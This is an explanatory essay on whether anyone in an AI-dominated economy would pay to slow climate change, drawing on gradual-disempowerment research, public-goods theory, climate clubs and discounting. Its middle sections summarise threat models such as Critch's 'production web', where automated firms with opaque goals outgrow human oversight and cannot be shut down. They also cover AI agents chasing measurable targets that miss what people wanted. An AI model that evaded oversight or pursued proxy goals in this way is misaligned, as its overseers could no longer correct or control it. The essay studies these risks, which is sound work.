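# Would anyone pay to stop climate change in an economy run by AI? Owners' incentives and human control of the future

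## The scenario, where it comes from and the five steps it depends on

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Unlike the better-known AI takeover scenario, it involves no machine rebellion or coup. People lose influence because institutions no longer depend on their participation. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have mostly discussed the idea in terms of jobs, income and political power. Applied to climate change, it raises the narrower question of whether anyone in an economy run by AI would still have both the money and the motive to deal with a slow problem that everybody shares.

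The scenario describes an AI-dominated economy some decades from now, in which AI systems and robots do most of the productive work. They run the mines, factories and power plants, design the goods, write the software and keep the accounts. Companies pay few wages, because a human employee costs more than a machine and does the job worse. The income goes to AI owners, meaning the people, companies and states that own advanced AI systems and the hardware and energy plants that run them.

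The planet is still warming, and stopping it would cost, say, 2% of world income every year for forty years. The owner of a chain of data centres declines to pay because the buildings have cooling, the family home stands on high ground, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. The finance ministry also declines, since most of its revenue comes from a handful of AI companies that could move abroad. Most citizens want the work done, but they live on a state allowance too small to cover the cost, and striking would have no effect because they have no jobs. The work goes unfunded year after year, and by the time the damage is obvious to everyone, the people who suffer most from it no longer have any way to force a change.

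Nobody in this story wants a hotter planet, and every machine does as its owner tells it. The outcome depends on five steps:

1. AI replaces human labour, and income flows to AI owners.
2. Owners gain less from slowing climate change than it would cost them, so they do not pay.
3. States that live on AI profits lose their reason to serve their citizens.
4. Everyone else lacks the money to pay and the leverage to make others pay.
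5. The threat goes unanswered, and the loss of human control becomes lasting.

The scenario requires all five steps to hold. It would fail if even one payer had enough money to stop climate change and enough reason to spend it.

### Why climate change is the usual example

Climate change is the standard example of a problem that is both shared and slow. A good part of the carbon dioxide a power plant emits today will still be in the air centuries from now, so warming depends on total emissions over time and very little on those of any single year. Much of the harm comes decades after the emission and spreads over the whole planet. River pollution is easier to deal with because the damage shows within months and the victims usually know whom to sue.

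A stable climate is what economists call a public good, which means it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Street lighting is a smaller example. A street lamp also benefits neighbours who didn't help pay for it, so each neighbour is tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit while others pay.

Suppose that cutting one tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of harm, which would otherwise be shared equally among twenty owners. An owner who makes the cut alone spends $50 to avoid $10 of harm, and so loses $40, although the world as a whole gains $150. Each owner therefore waits for the others to act. If all twenty cut a tonne, each would spend $50 and avoid $200 of harm. They would all benefit from an agreement to make the cuts, but none of them has reason to carry it out alone.

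The delay between emissions and the damage they cause also weakens an owner's incentive to prevent that damage. People and firms usually count a future loss for less than the same loss today, and the discount rate is how much less they count it for each year of delay. At a rate of 5%, $100 of damage fifty years away counts as about $9 now, compared with $61 at 1%. For damage a century away, the figures are less than $1 and $37. An owner who could earn a high return by investing in new machines would have a commercial reason to use a high rate, which would make the later damage from today's emissions count for almost nothing.

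### Who does the work and who gets the money

Step 1 is a claim about the labour share, the part of national income that people receive as pay for their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave the wider idea its name, reports that the American labour share has been about 60% for over a century and that household spending makes up around 70% of the US economy. These figures reflect a loop in which people earn money by producing things, then influence what gets produced by what they buy. A shopper can find coffee in any rich city because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because the shopper has wages to spend.

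If AI does the work, households lose their main income. They also lose most of their importance as customers, unless governments redistribute on a scale never seen before.

An obvious objection is that the labour share held steady through electrification and the spread of computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an argument from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complex work. AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work, leaving them no such work to move into. The argument is reasonable, but it is a forecast, and the labour share's long stability is evidence against it until that share starts to fall.

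In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025, Drago and Laine describe how AI might replace workers within a single company. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Most firms dislike mass dismissals, so they start by hiring fewer junior staff. They then lay people off during a recession or after a bad quarter, and as the systems improve, the cuts move up through management towards the top. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". They allow that regulation, unions, sceptical managers and high running costs could all slow it, and that some industries would resist longer than others.

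Wages could fall even for people who keep their jobs. Drago and Laine borrow three reasons from the analyst Matthew Barnett. First, adding many machine workers makes labour plentiful and capital scarce, so the returns go to capital. Second, land and other things in fixed supply take a growing share of output. Third, people need to earn enough to eat, but machines can do the work for less than that.

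The winners in this account are the people who own the land, computing hardware, robots and energy that the machines need. This matters for the climate because the owners who would have to pay for cleaner energy also buy or sell the most energy.

### Why states and companies look after people

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations take care of ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money as taxpayers, workers or customers, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax builds schools because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. A technology company that is short of engineers offers perks such as free laundry to keep them. Once AI earns the money, the financial reason disappears. Drago and Laine call the result the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that affects many states that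 depend on oil revenue.

This is step 3. Drago and Laine also suggest watching government revenue for early signs of the curse. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They expect that share to rise as wages shrink, and would conclude that the curse has set in if a government's budget came to look like an oil state's.

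Drago and Laine's example of the teacher also applies to the climate, although they do not draw the parallel. Most parents would still want a human to teach their children, but a state that no longer profits from educated workers would have little reason to fund the school. Similarly, the public could want a stable climate as much as ever while the funding for it disappeared. Drago and Laine add that competition puts generous states at a disadvantage, since a country that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind one that does not. By the same reasoning, a government would hesitate to put a heavy carbon tax on data centres.

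Drago and Laine consider three ways AI might free people from this kind of competition: abundance could soften every conflict, one company or country could come to rule all the others, or AI could provide new tools for making and keeping agreements. On abundance, they reply that greed and rivalry have no natural stopping point. The other two matter for public goods because a sole ruler has nobody to free ride on, and a reliable agreement would prevent free riding. Drago and Laine reject rule by one actor as too dangerous, because nobody could remove a corrupt ruler. They like the idea of better agreements but expect the tools to arrive after AI has already replaced most labour. The scenario depends heavily on this judgement about timing.

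Kulveit and colleagues make a broader case in six claims. The first is that economies, states and cultures now serve human wishes fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. The second is that two kinds of control keep them serving people. Explicit control is what people do on purpose, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit control exists because institutions need people. A tax office cannot run without clerks, and a general cannot put down a protest if the soldiers refuse. The third claim is that both kinds of control weaken as institutions rely less on human labour and thought. The fourth is that where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. The fifth is that problems in one system spread to others, since a company with money can buy influence over the law and use the law to make more money. The last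 is that people end up unable to direct resources or events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. The argument appeared in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

Pollution looks like a clear case of the market rewarding harmful behaviour that AI would pursue more effectively. When firms can emit for free, the market already favours those that do, and more capable firms will exploit that advantage more. Kulveit and colleagues do not develop this point. They mention externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a deal, in a footnote about why real markets depart from the ideal.

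The strongest reason to doubt step 3 is that citizens keep the vote in this account, so someone without a job can still vote for a carbon tax. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control may matter more than elections even in democracies, and they expect politicians to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them. Both ideas are plausible. But if they are wrong, and elections are mostly enough to control the government, then a state funded by AI profits could still pay to limit climate change because its voters wanted it to.

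### How much people lose, and for how long

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, or even grow richer, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, for instance because machines outbid them for land and energy.

Step 4, the claim that ordinary people cannot pay, depends on whether their disempowerment is relative or absolute. Suppose the world economy grows tenfold and people who don't own AI together receive only a tenth of the income. They would still have as much as the whole world earns today, enough to buy a great deal of climate protection unless its cost had grown along with the economy. Free riding would still be an obstacle, because billions of people would have to pool their money, and arranging that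 is a large part of what states are for. So under relative disempowerment step 4 depends largely on step 3, the state's loss of interest in ordinary people, while under absolute disempowerment it holds even without step 3.

The other half of step 4 concerns leverage, which people have today partly because they can strike and protest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes lose their force once an employer can use machines instead, and that a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might stop unrest before it grew large enough to matter. Even autocrats have so far needed people to staff the police and the army, and an automated force would remove that check on their power.

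Step 5 makes a bad situation permanent. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish between catastrophes that humanity can eventually recover from and existential ones, after which it can never regain its full potential. They count permanent disempowerment as existential. Their category of "systemic" risk also matches the scenario well. It covers harm that emerges from the way AI fits into society, without any single system having to misbehave.

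*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people's loss of influence would be permanent because every remedy depends on something that is itself weakening. If the state hands out income to replace lost wages, people become more dependent on a state that depends less on them. A country that holds back on AI to protect its citizens' influence risks becoming poorer and weaker than its rivals. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from the shift to AI have more and more money to spend on politics.

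Step 5 combines neglect of climate change with a permanent loss of human control, but either can happen without the other. A society may neglect climate change for decades and still be able to change its mind. One can also imagine the owners fixing the climate for their own reasons after everyone else has lost control. Failure to pay for stopping climate change would be a symptom of lost control, and perhaps a cause of further loss if the damage fell hardest on people who already had little power. It would not by itself prove that the loss was permanent.

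### Industries that need no habitable Earth

Step 2 has the least support in this literature. The closest match is a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In the story, software becomes able to do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it make deals faster, and the rest fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Critch calls this network, which needs nothing from firms outside it, the "production web".

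For a while people benefit, because the web sells them many cheap goods. The low prices also make it hard to show in court that the companies do harm. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people understand that the companies' aims do not include human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to daily needs for anyone to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then slowly run out, because the machines do not need them.

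Critch tells several versions of the story. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers do, or banks might automate to keep up with the production web. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives events, no matter who takes each step. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, and the countries with the loosest rules attract the most business and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or decline. The same pattern comes up in arguments about carbon taxes and factories that move abroad.

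The story's treatment of owners is a weak point. Nobody knows what goals Critch's companies have, and even their boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve humanity. But a company that faithfully obeyed its shareholders would automate just as quickly, and it would have no reason to use up the air they breathe.

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, describes a scenario that does not require machines to disobey people. He divides industry into a machine economy, which builds and maintains machines through work such as mining, manufacturing, freight and utilities, and a human economy, which serves people and is of no use to machines, including health care, farming, education and care for the environment. In the scenario, which he calls industrial dehumanization, the machine economy grows and the human economy withers, with the consent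 of some of the people in charge. Critch guesses that between 1 and 10% of humanity would go along with this, out of selfishness, short-sightedness, dislike of humanity or a belief that AI deserves to take over. He bases the guess on his own conversations with colleagues in AI, which are weak evidence about people in general.

Global warming does come up in this essay, as a comparison. Critch's illustration of short-sightedness is the oil executive who does nothing about it.

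A later story comes closer to the scenario's other steps. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots make up most of the workforce, customers and voters. Landholders earn more from farmland by using it for solar panels and other machine infrastructure than by growing crops. Pollution that poisons people but not robots rises in some regions. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to change this, and most of them starve. This is step 4 in its bleakest form, but it is an awkward precedent for the climate version because the machines run on solar power and people die for lack of land, with warming playing no part.

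None of these texts works out the climate case. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* explain why institutions might stop serving people, but neither applies the argument to emissions. Critch's stories end in environmental ruin, but the cause is machines with alien goals or people who do not mind human extinction. The claim that ordinary, self-interested owners would decline to pay for a stable climate is an inference from the free-rider problem.

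Free riding makes the climate version more robust than the production web in one respect, because it requires no hidden goals or ill will. Owners who breathe the air, dislike the heat and fully control their machines could still each leave the others to pay. In another respect, free riding makes the climate version more fragile. The twenty owners in the earlier example refuse because each bears only 5% of the harm. An owner who bore more than a quarter of it would save more than the $50 the cut costs, and would pay without any agreement. An economy in which a few people own nearly everything might contain such owners.

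## Economic theory: who pays for a shared good when a few own nearly everything

Step 2 is the claim that owners gain less from slowing climate change than it would cost them, and so do not pay. Economists have studied the general form of this question since the 1950s, and their main result counts against the scenario. People who are equally rich tend to buy far too little of a good they share, but someone who owns nearly everything has a strong reason to buy most of it, even if everyone else contributes nothing. Such an owner would therefore neglect the climate only if they were nearly indifferent to the damage.

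### How much of a shared good is enough

The modern theory starts with a 1954 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. He defined a shared good as one that people enjoy in common, so that one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). For example, when one farmer benefits from predictable seasons, the neighbours can still benefit just as much.

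With an ordinary good such as bread, bakers should keep baking as long as some buyer will pay the cost of another loaf. With a shared good, everybody uses the same unit, so the cost of that unit has to be compared with the sum of what all of them would pay for it. Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount is

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT

Here MRS, the marginal rate of substitution, is how much private spending a person would give up for one more unit of the shared good. MRT, the marginal rate of transformation, is how much private spending the economy must give up to produce that unit. In the earlier example, a one-tonne cut in emissions cost $50, and twenty owners each valued it at $10, for a total of $200. The cut passes Samuelson's test, but no single owner would make it, because that owner would pay $50 for a benefit worth $10 to them.

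Samuelson did not expect markets to provide the efficient amount of a shared good. Economic Sociology's *Paul Samuelson* (2017) recounts his point that each person gains by sending "false signals" about how much they want the good. An owner who expected to pay in proportion to stated concern would claim not to mind climate change, so what owners say about it is poor evidence of whether they are indifferent.

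### When the largest beneficiary pays alone

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the size of a group largely determines whether its members will pay for something they all want. In the encyclopedia entry *Collective Action*, Olson (2008) explains that a member who acts alone receives a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. In the larger group, nobody bothers to bargain, because one member's refusal makes no noticeable difference to the others.

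Olson argued that unequal groups behave differently because the member who wants the good most will buy some of it whatever the others do. The others get that amount free, and if it is as much as they would have bought themselves, they have no reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and found it in military alliances, where large members pay more than their share of the cost. Microsoft may be a present-day example, since it pays other firms to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

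The standard model of giving toward a shared good comes from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), *On the private provision of public goods*. Each person decides how much to give while taking everyone else's gifts as fixed, and the outcome is a set of gifts where nobody wants to change their own. Under weak assumptions there is exactly one such outcome.

A small example shows how ownership affects it. Ten people hold a total wealth of 100. Each divides their wealth between private spending, x, and gifts to a shared good, whose total amount is G. One unit of money buys one unit of the good, and each person tries to maximise

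(1 − a) ln x + a ln G

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The number a is the weight a person gives to the shared good. At a = 0.1, someone who had to provide it alone would spend a tenth of their wealth on it.

A contributor keeps giving until the last unit of money is worth the same in either use, which happens when (1 − a)/x = a/G. Every contributor with the same a therefore ends up with the same private spending, x = (1 − a)G/a, however rich they were at the start. If there are k contributors who hold wealth W between them, their wealth covers the good and their private spending, so W = G + kx. Substituting for x gives

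G = aW / (a + k(1 − a))

When all ten people have a = 0.1, the efficient amount is 10 under Samuelson's condition. The table compares this amount with what they would provide without any agreement.

| Who holds the wealth of 100 | Who contributes | Amount provided |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people hold 10 each | All ten | 1.1 |
| Five hold 18 each, five hold 2 each | The five rich people | 2.0 |
| Two hold 45 each, eight share 10 | The two rich people | 4.7 |
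| One holds 90, nine share 10 | The rich person | 9 |
| One holds 90 with a = 0.01, nine share 10 | The rich person | 0.9 |
| One holds 90 with a = 0, nine share 10 | The other nine | 0.12 |

Ten equal owners provide about a ninth of the efficient amount, while a single owner who holds 90 provides nine-tenths of it. These proportions barely change if the good is cheaper relative to the economy. With a = 0.02, matching the 2% of world income in the opening story, the efficient amount is 2, of which ten equal owners would provide 0.2 units and the single large owner 1.8.

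Ordinary people can be worse off even when more climate protection is provided. The nine poorer people in the fourth row have only 1.1 each for private spending, compared with 9.9 when wealth was equal, and the extra climate protection is far too small to make up for that loss.

Shifting wealth among contributors leaves the total they provide unchanged, as long as the same people go on contributing. This is the model's best-known result, and Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) prove a version of it in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature. If the two rich people in the table held 47 and 43, they would still provide 4.7 between them, because the richer one would give more and the other would give less by the same amount. This holds only over a narrow range of wealth, because an owner whose wealth fell below about 42.6 would stop contributing. If the two held 60 and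 30, the richer owner would provide 6 alone.

The review also describes a counterintuitive result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. If only one of three people contributes to a shared good, and $1 is moved from each of the other two to the contributor, the contributor is $2 richer and gives more. All three are better off if the extra amount of the good is worth over $1 to each person who lost a dollar. Faias and colleagues add that in a large population with the same preferences, only the richest person contributes.

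*The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions* (Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, 1996) tested the model in a laboratory. Groups as a whole behaved as the model predicted, but low-income people gave more than predicted and high-income people gave less. This is a reason not to rely on the fourth row of the table, where the outcome depends entirely on one rich person.

In the last two rows, the owner of 90 cares less about the shared good than other people do. Provision would not fall to the level that ten equal owners would reach until that owner gave the good only about an eighth of the weight that others give it. If the owner gave it no weight, the other nine would provide 0.12.

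The last row is also relevant to step 4, the claim that everyone else lacks the money and the leverage. Even if the nine overcame free riding completely and acted as one, they would provide only 1, because they have only 10 to spend. That is slightly less than equals would provide without coordinating. The nine would probably not cooperate perfectly either. Olson observed that large groups stay organised only through "selective incentives", which reward members who pay their share or punish those who do not. A trade union, for example, can make membership a condition of employment. The unemployed have no such means and no workplace at which to gather, and Olson found that they were organised nowhere. Most people in an AI-dominated economy would be in the same position.

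The example makes two assumptions that favour payment. First, it assumes that the amount a person will spend on the shared good rises in proportion to their wealth. This is reasonable if climate change threatens the wealth itself, but less so if it threatens only the owner's comfort, since a person ten times richer does not suffer ten times more from heat. Second, it uses a logarithm, so utility falls without limit as G approaches zero, and anyone who cares about the good at all will provide some of it if nobody else does. The more general version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* allows an outcome in which nobody contributes, because even the first unit is worth less to each person than the private spending it would replace.

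### What would make an owner indifferent

The data-centre owner in the opening story has cooling and a house on high ground. This protection is cheap for a very rich person, and its price does not rise with the size of the fortune. It removes the owner's discomfort as a reason to pay to stop climate change. But it does not protect the owner's assets, so it is enough to make the owner indifferent only if those assets are safe too. Someone who owned 90% of the world's productive assets would own most of what storms, floods and droughts could destroy.

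Whether they would be safe depends on how climate damage reaches owners. Today much of it passes through people. Workers slow down in the heat, harvests fail, and households with less money buy less. These losses hurt companies that need workers and customers, but would matter much less in an economy of machines that traded mainly with one another. Extreme weather would still do damage. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, attribute the large economic losses they find to extreme events that accompany a hotter planet, including heat waves, droughts, rainstorms and windstorms. A windstorm can wreck a solar farm whether or not anyone works there, and a drought can leave a power plant short of cooling water. Automation would probably lower an owner's losses from warming, but the claim that it would reduce them to an eighth of what other people suffer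 is much stronger, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

Competition could stop even a worried owner from paying to protect the climate. Money spent on the climate can't be spent on new machines, and a rival who spends everything on machines may take that owner's customers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* by Dasdan (2026) analyses this kind of competition. Everyone is trapped in a bad outcome if each actor does better by refusing to hold back, whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if everyone held back. In Dasdan's simplified model of firms competing for a fixed amount of revenue, these conditions can both hold, and every firm then expands output even though firms and workers would all gain from general restraint. Dasdan also scores several real problems for severity and ranks the governance of transformative AI above climate change. The ranking is weak evidence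 because the scores are Dasdan's own judgements, but the two problems would compound each other if owners had to win an AI race before they could spend money on the climate.

In the worked example, rivalry effectively raises the price of climate spending. Suppose each unit an owner spends on the climate eventually costs ten units of private wealth, because rivals pull ahead. The owner of 90 would then provide 0.9 instead of 9, the same as if that owner had become nearly indifferent to the climate. But someone who holds 90% of everything has no close rivals. Rivalry is a much greater problem among two or five owners of similar size, who already provide less because each waits for the others. The scenario therefore fits a few large, competing owners best and a single dominant owner worst.

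A few very large owners can also talk to one another. Olson expected small groups to bargain their way to a good outcome, given enough time, because each member can see how its own conduct affects the rest. Dasdan likewise gives a condition under which repeated dealings sustain cooperation, with everyone holding back until someone defects. That condition is easier to meet when players are patient and spot cheating quickly, and large emissions are fairly hard to hide. But owners who can coordinate climate spending can also coordinate lobbying against a carbon tax. Olson thought collective action mostly favoured groups that were already well placed.

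Finally, a company might have no human beneficiary who could suffer from climate change. Critch's production web is an extreme case, in which even the companies' boards cannot tell whom the companies serve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes how this could happen more gradually. As AI agents become cheaper, firms deploy them faster than people can check their work. The agents use real resources to meet measurable targets but miss what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues call the end point a "Hollow Economy", in which recorded output soars while the benefit to people falls.

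They do not apply this to climate change. By extension, a firm pursuing a sales target would treat a hotter planet as a cost only when it affected sales. That would put the firm in the last row of the table, where a is close to zero. The firm would also need to control a large part of the world's wealth with no shareholder able to redirect it, which is a bigger break with present company law than anything else in this list. Catalini and colleagues also describe a better possible outcome, in which people learn to check AI work at scale and public goods become far cheaper to provide. A lower price would help a great deal, since in the example a sole owner buys twice as much of the shared good when its price halves.

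### Investors who own the whole market

The three biggest managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, are already close to being a single large owner. Index funds buy shares in every company on a broad list, so these managers hold large stakes across the stock market. A fund that owns part of an oil company also owns part of the farms, insurers and ports that the company's emissions may damage. In theory, the fund's managers should want the oil company to stop emitting whenever the damage to the fund's other holdings exceeds the oil company's profit.

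*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) traces how far this idea has spread. In 2011, a report by the United Nations-backed Principles for Responsible Investment called large asset managers "universal owners" and argued that reducing environmental harm was in their financial interest. In 2017, the head of Japan's government pension fund said that the fund's returns depended mainly on the whole market, so it would hire social and environmental experts. In a survey of 861 finance academics, professionals, regulators and policy economists, 48% named institutional investors among the three most important forces that could move companies to cut emissions. These examples show that many informed people believe the argument, but not that the funds have cut emissions.

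Tallarita thinks the funds will achieve little. Most companies, including most big emitters, either have no publicly traded shares or have a dominant shareholder who can ignore them. Tallarita examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world index. Among those outside the United States, Canada and Britain, companies in which insiders held more than 20% of the shares made up 94% by weight.

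Even where the funds have influence, they bear only part of the harm. They lose money when climate change hurts large listed companies, but not when it hurts small firms or households. Their holdings are also weighted towards rich countries, which are less vulnerable to warming. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds earned only 8% of their revenue there. Investors also appear to discount future losses at about 7% a year, while most experts would use 1 to 3% for climate damage.

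The managers also have a conflict of interest, because each runs dozens of funds with different holdings. An article in ProMarket (2022) describes a hypothetical climate measure that takes $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and adds $1.3 trillion to all other listed companies. An owner of the entire market would gain $300 billion. A real fund holds only part of the market, so it would gain or lose depending on how much of its money was in oil, and a manager could not serve all its funds at once. The legal scholar Zohar Goshen and a co-author agree that universal owners lack the incentive to campaign against particular companies. They see more promise in politics, where such investors could press companies to stop lobbying against the environmental laws they say they support.

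Several of these objections would be weaker in an economy with one dominant owner, who would control companies directly, have no separate clients to please, and be unable to avoid harm by holding shares in only some countries. The objection about households would become more serious. A fund today suffers at least indirectly when heat makes people poorer, because people are the workers and customers of the companies it owns. Once they are neither, the harm they suffer would barely affect the portfolio's value. The universal owner would then pay to protect machines, and people would benefit only to the extent that they need the same climate as machines. People may still benefit quite a lot from cuts in carbon dioxide emissions, since these limit warming for everyone. But if the owner could protect the machines more cheaply with sea walls and better cooling, it would do that instead.

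### Free riding between states, and climate clubs

States have the same problem as owners, and economists have studied it in more detail. The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model of it in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015). It uses the social cost of carbon, which is the total present value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In the model, a country that acts alone sets its carbon price at

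own carbon price = share of world output × social cost of carbon

because it counts only the harm that falls within its borders. When countries differ only in size, the average price across the world, weighted by output, equals the efficient price multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. Economists call that sum the Herfindahl index. For ten equal countries it is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. For the actual countries of the world it is about 12%, so states acting separately would price carbon at roughly an eighth of the efficient level.

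Nordhaus wrote about countries, but the formula applies equally to owners who suffer damage in proportion to their income. Ten equal owners would reach 10% of the efficient price. If one owner held 90% and nine others shared the rest, the figure would be 81%. The worked example gave 11% and 90%. The two models use different assumptions about preferences and costs, so their similar results make the effect of concentration look fairly robust.

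Voluntary agreements between states tend to stay small. Two countries that join forces gain by counting each other's damage and raising their carbon prices. But each new member pushes the agreed price further above what any member would choose alone, so leaving becomes more tempting, particularly because the others will keep cutting emissions. In Nordhaus's model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten countries would split into five pairs and reach a fifth of the efficient price. The underlying difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, is that a subgroup may gain by paying for everyone but cannot punish free riders by refusing to pay without also harming itself.

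Nordhaus's answer is a climate club, whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from countries outside the club. The tariff is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because it punishes countries for staying out. As long as it is small, it also benefits the countries that impose it, so they have no reason to waive it.

Nordhaus calculates what the United States would gain or lose by joining a climate club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Without tariffs, joining would cost it $11.9 billion a year and avoid $10.7 billion of climate damage, a net loss of $1.2 billion. Staying out would cost $0.3 billion and still avoid $7.3 billion of damage, mostly because other countries would cut their emissions. The United States would therefore be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, staying out would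 also cost it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. It would then be $44.1 billion a year better off joining.

In Nordhaus's model of fifteen regions, no country joined a club without tariffs. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring everyone in, and at $50 a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100 the club largely failed, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price but the penalty for staying out does not, so most countries preferred to accept the tariffs. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and that governments would rewrite trade law to allow the tariffs, and he warned that the scheme could damage the world trading system. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes a less demanding version with the United States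 and the European Union at its core. They would price carbon at 60% of the global social cost, and other countries would have to charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. Iverson calculates that this would cut emissions four and a half times as much as states would on their own.

Bilal and Känzig conclude that large economies may not need a club at all. They estimate damage from changes in global temperature, whereas most earlier work used local temperature, and find losses several times larger. By their figures, a tonne of carbon dioxide costs the United States $226 in domestic damage and the European Union $216. Each would then gain by decarbonising more than 80% of its economy, even if nobody else acted. With conventional damage estimates, the domestic figures fall to $22 and $28 a tonne, and only about 30% would be worth decarbonising. Bilal and Känzig caution that the margins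 of error are wide and that they applied an American cost curve to Europe because no comparable European one was available.

Their result matters as much for owners as for states. An owner who had a tenth of world income and suffered a tenth of the damage would pay up to $2.40 to avoid a tonne of emissions if the social cost of carbon were $24, Nordhaus's central estimate. At the worldwide figure of $1,367 that Bilal and Känzig use, the same owner would pay up to about $137. On the higher estimate, several large owners could each have reason to pay for deep cuts without any agreement. Step 2 therefore depends on the size of the damage as well as on who owns what. High damage would, by Nordhaus's reasoning, make it harder to hold together a club that set its carbon price at the full efficient level, though the club would also be less necessary.

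All these calculations assume that a government counts its citizens' losses as its own. A state that lived on AI profits and had stopped serving its citizens, as step 3 describes, would count only the damage to its revenue, so its carbon price would be lower. A tariff could still influence it, because a government that cares only about income still has reason to avoid losing trade. But the tariff would work only if the state's AI companies sold a lot abroad and if enough other governments to start the club still wanted a stable climate.

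## Growth models: emissions, damage and the value of the future in an AI-run economy

The theory of shared goods takes the size of the economy as given, but an AI-dominated economy might grow faster than any in history. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts that range from an extra few per cent of output over a decade to explosive growth, in which AI speeds up research and replaces human labour. At 20% a year, an economy doubles in less than four years and is about 9,100 times larger after 50 years.

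Such growth mainly affects step 2, the claim that owners gain less from slowing climate change than it would cost them. People who expect to be far richer in the future give less weight to losses they would suffer then, and heat may do less damage to an economy without human workers. But growth also makes a fixed bill for protecting the climate easier to pay, unless energy use and emissions grow along with output.

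### What a loss in fifty years is worth today

Economists usually choose a discount rate with the Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 article by Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of a person's consumption. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the rate at which people discount wellbeing simply because it comes later. The term η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer. If η is 1, a dollar means half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 1.5, about a third as much.

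Suppose climate change will cause a loss of $1 trillion in fifty years, ρ is 1% and η is 1.5. With growth of 2%, the discount rate is 4% and the loss counts as about $141 billion today. With growth of 20%, the rate is 31% and the same loss counts as about $1.4 million. An owner who used that rate would refuse to spend $2 million now to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Someone whose consumption does not grow would discount at only 1% and count the loss as $608 billion.

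Climate economists have disagreed for years about which discount rate to use. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts Nicholas Stern, who used a low rate and called for fast, deep cuts in emissions, with William Nordhaus, who used a higher rate and recommended slower action. Their rates differed by only a few percentage points, whereas growth of 20% would add 27 points to the rate in the example, even if nobody's ethical views changed.

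The $1.4 million figure is based on a loss that stays at $1 trillion while the economy grows 9,100-fold. Climate change might instead destroy a fixed share of output, since a larger economy has more to lose. The table compares the two cases for a loss that would be $1 trillion in an economy of today's size.

| Yearly growth | η | Present value of a fixed loss | Present value of a loss that grows with output |
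|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | $608 billion | $608 billion |
| 2% | 1.5 | $141 billion | $379 billion |
| 20% | 1.5 | $1.4 million | $12.5 billion |
| 2% | 1 | $228 billion | $614 billion |
| 20% | 1 | $73 million | $660 billion |

If damage grows with output and η is 1, fast growth barely changes the present value of the damage, because the damage grows about as quickly as discounting shrinks it. If η is 1.5, fast growth still cuts that present value to about a thirtieth.

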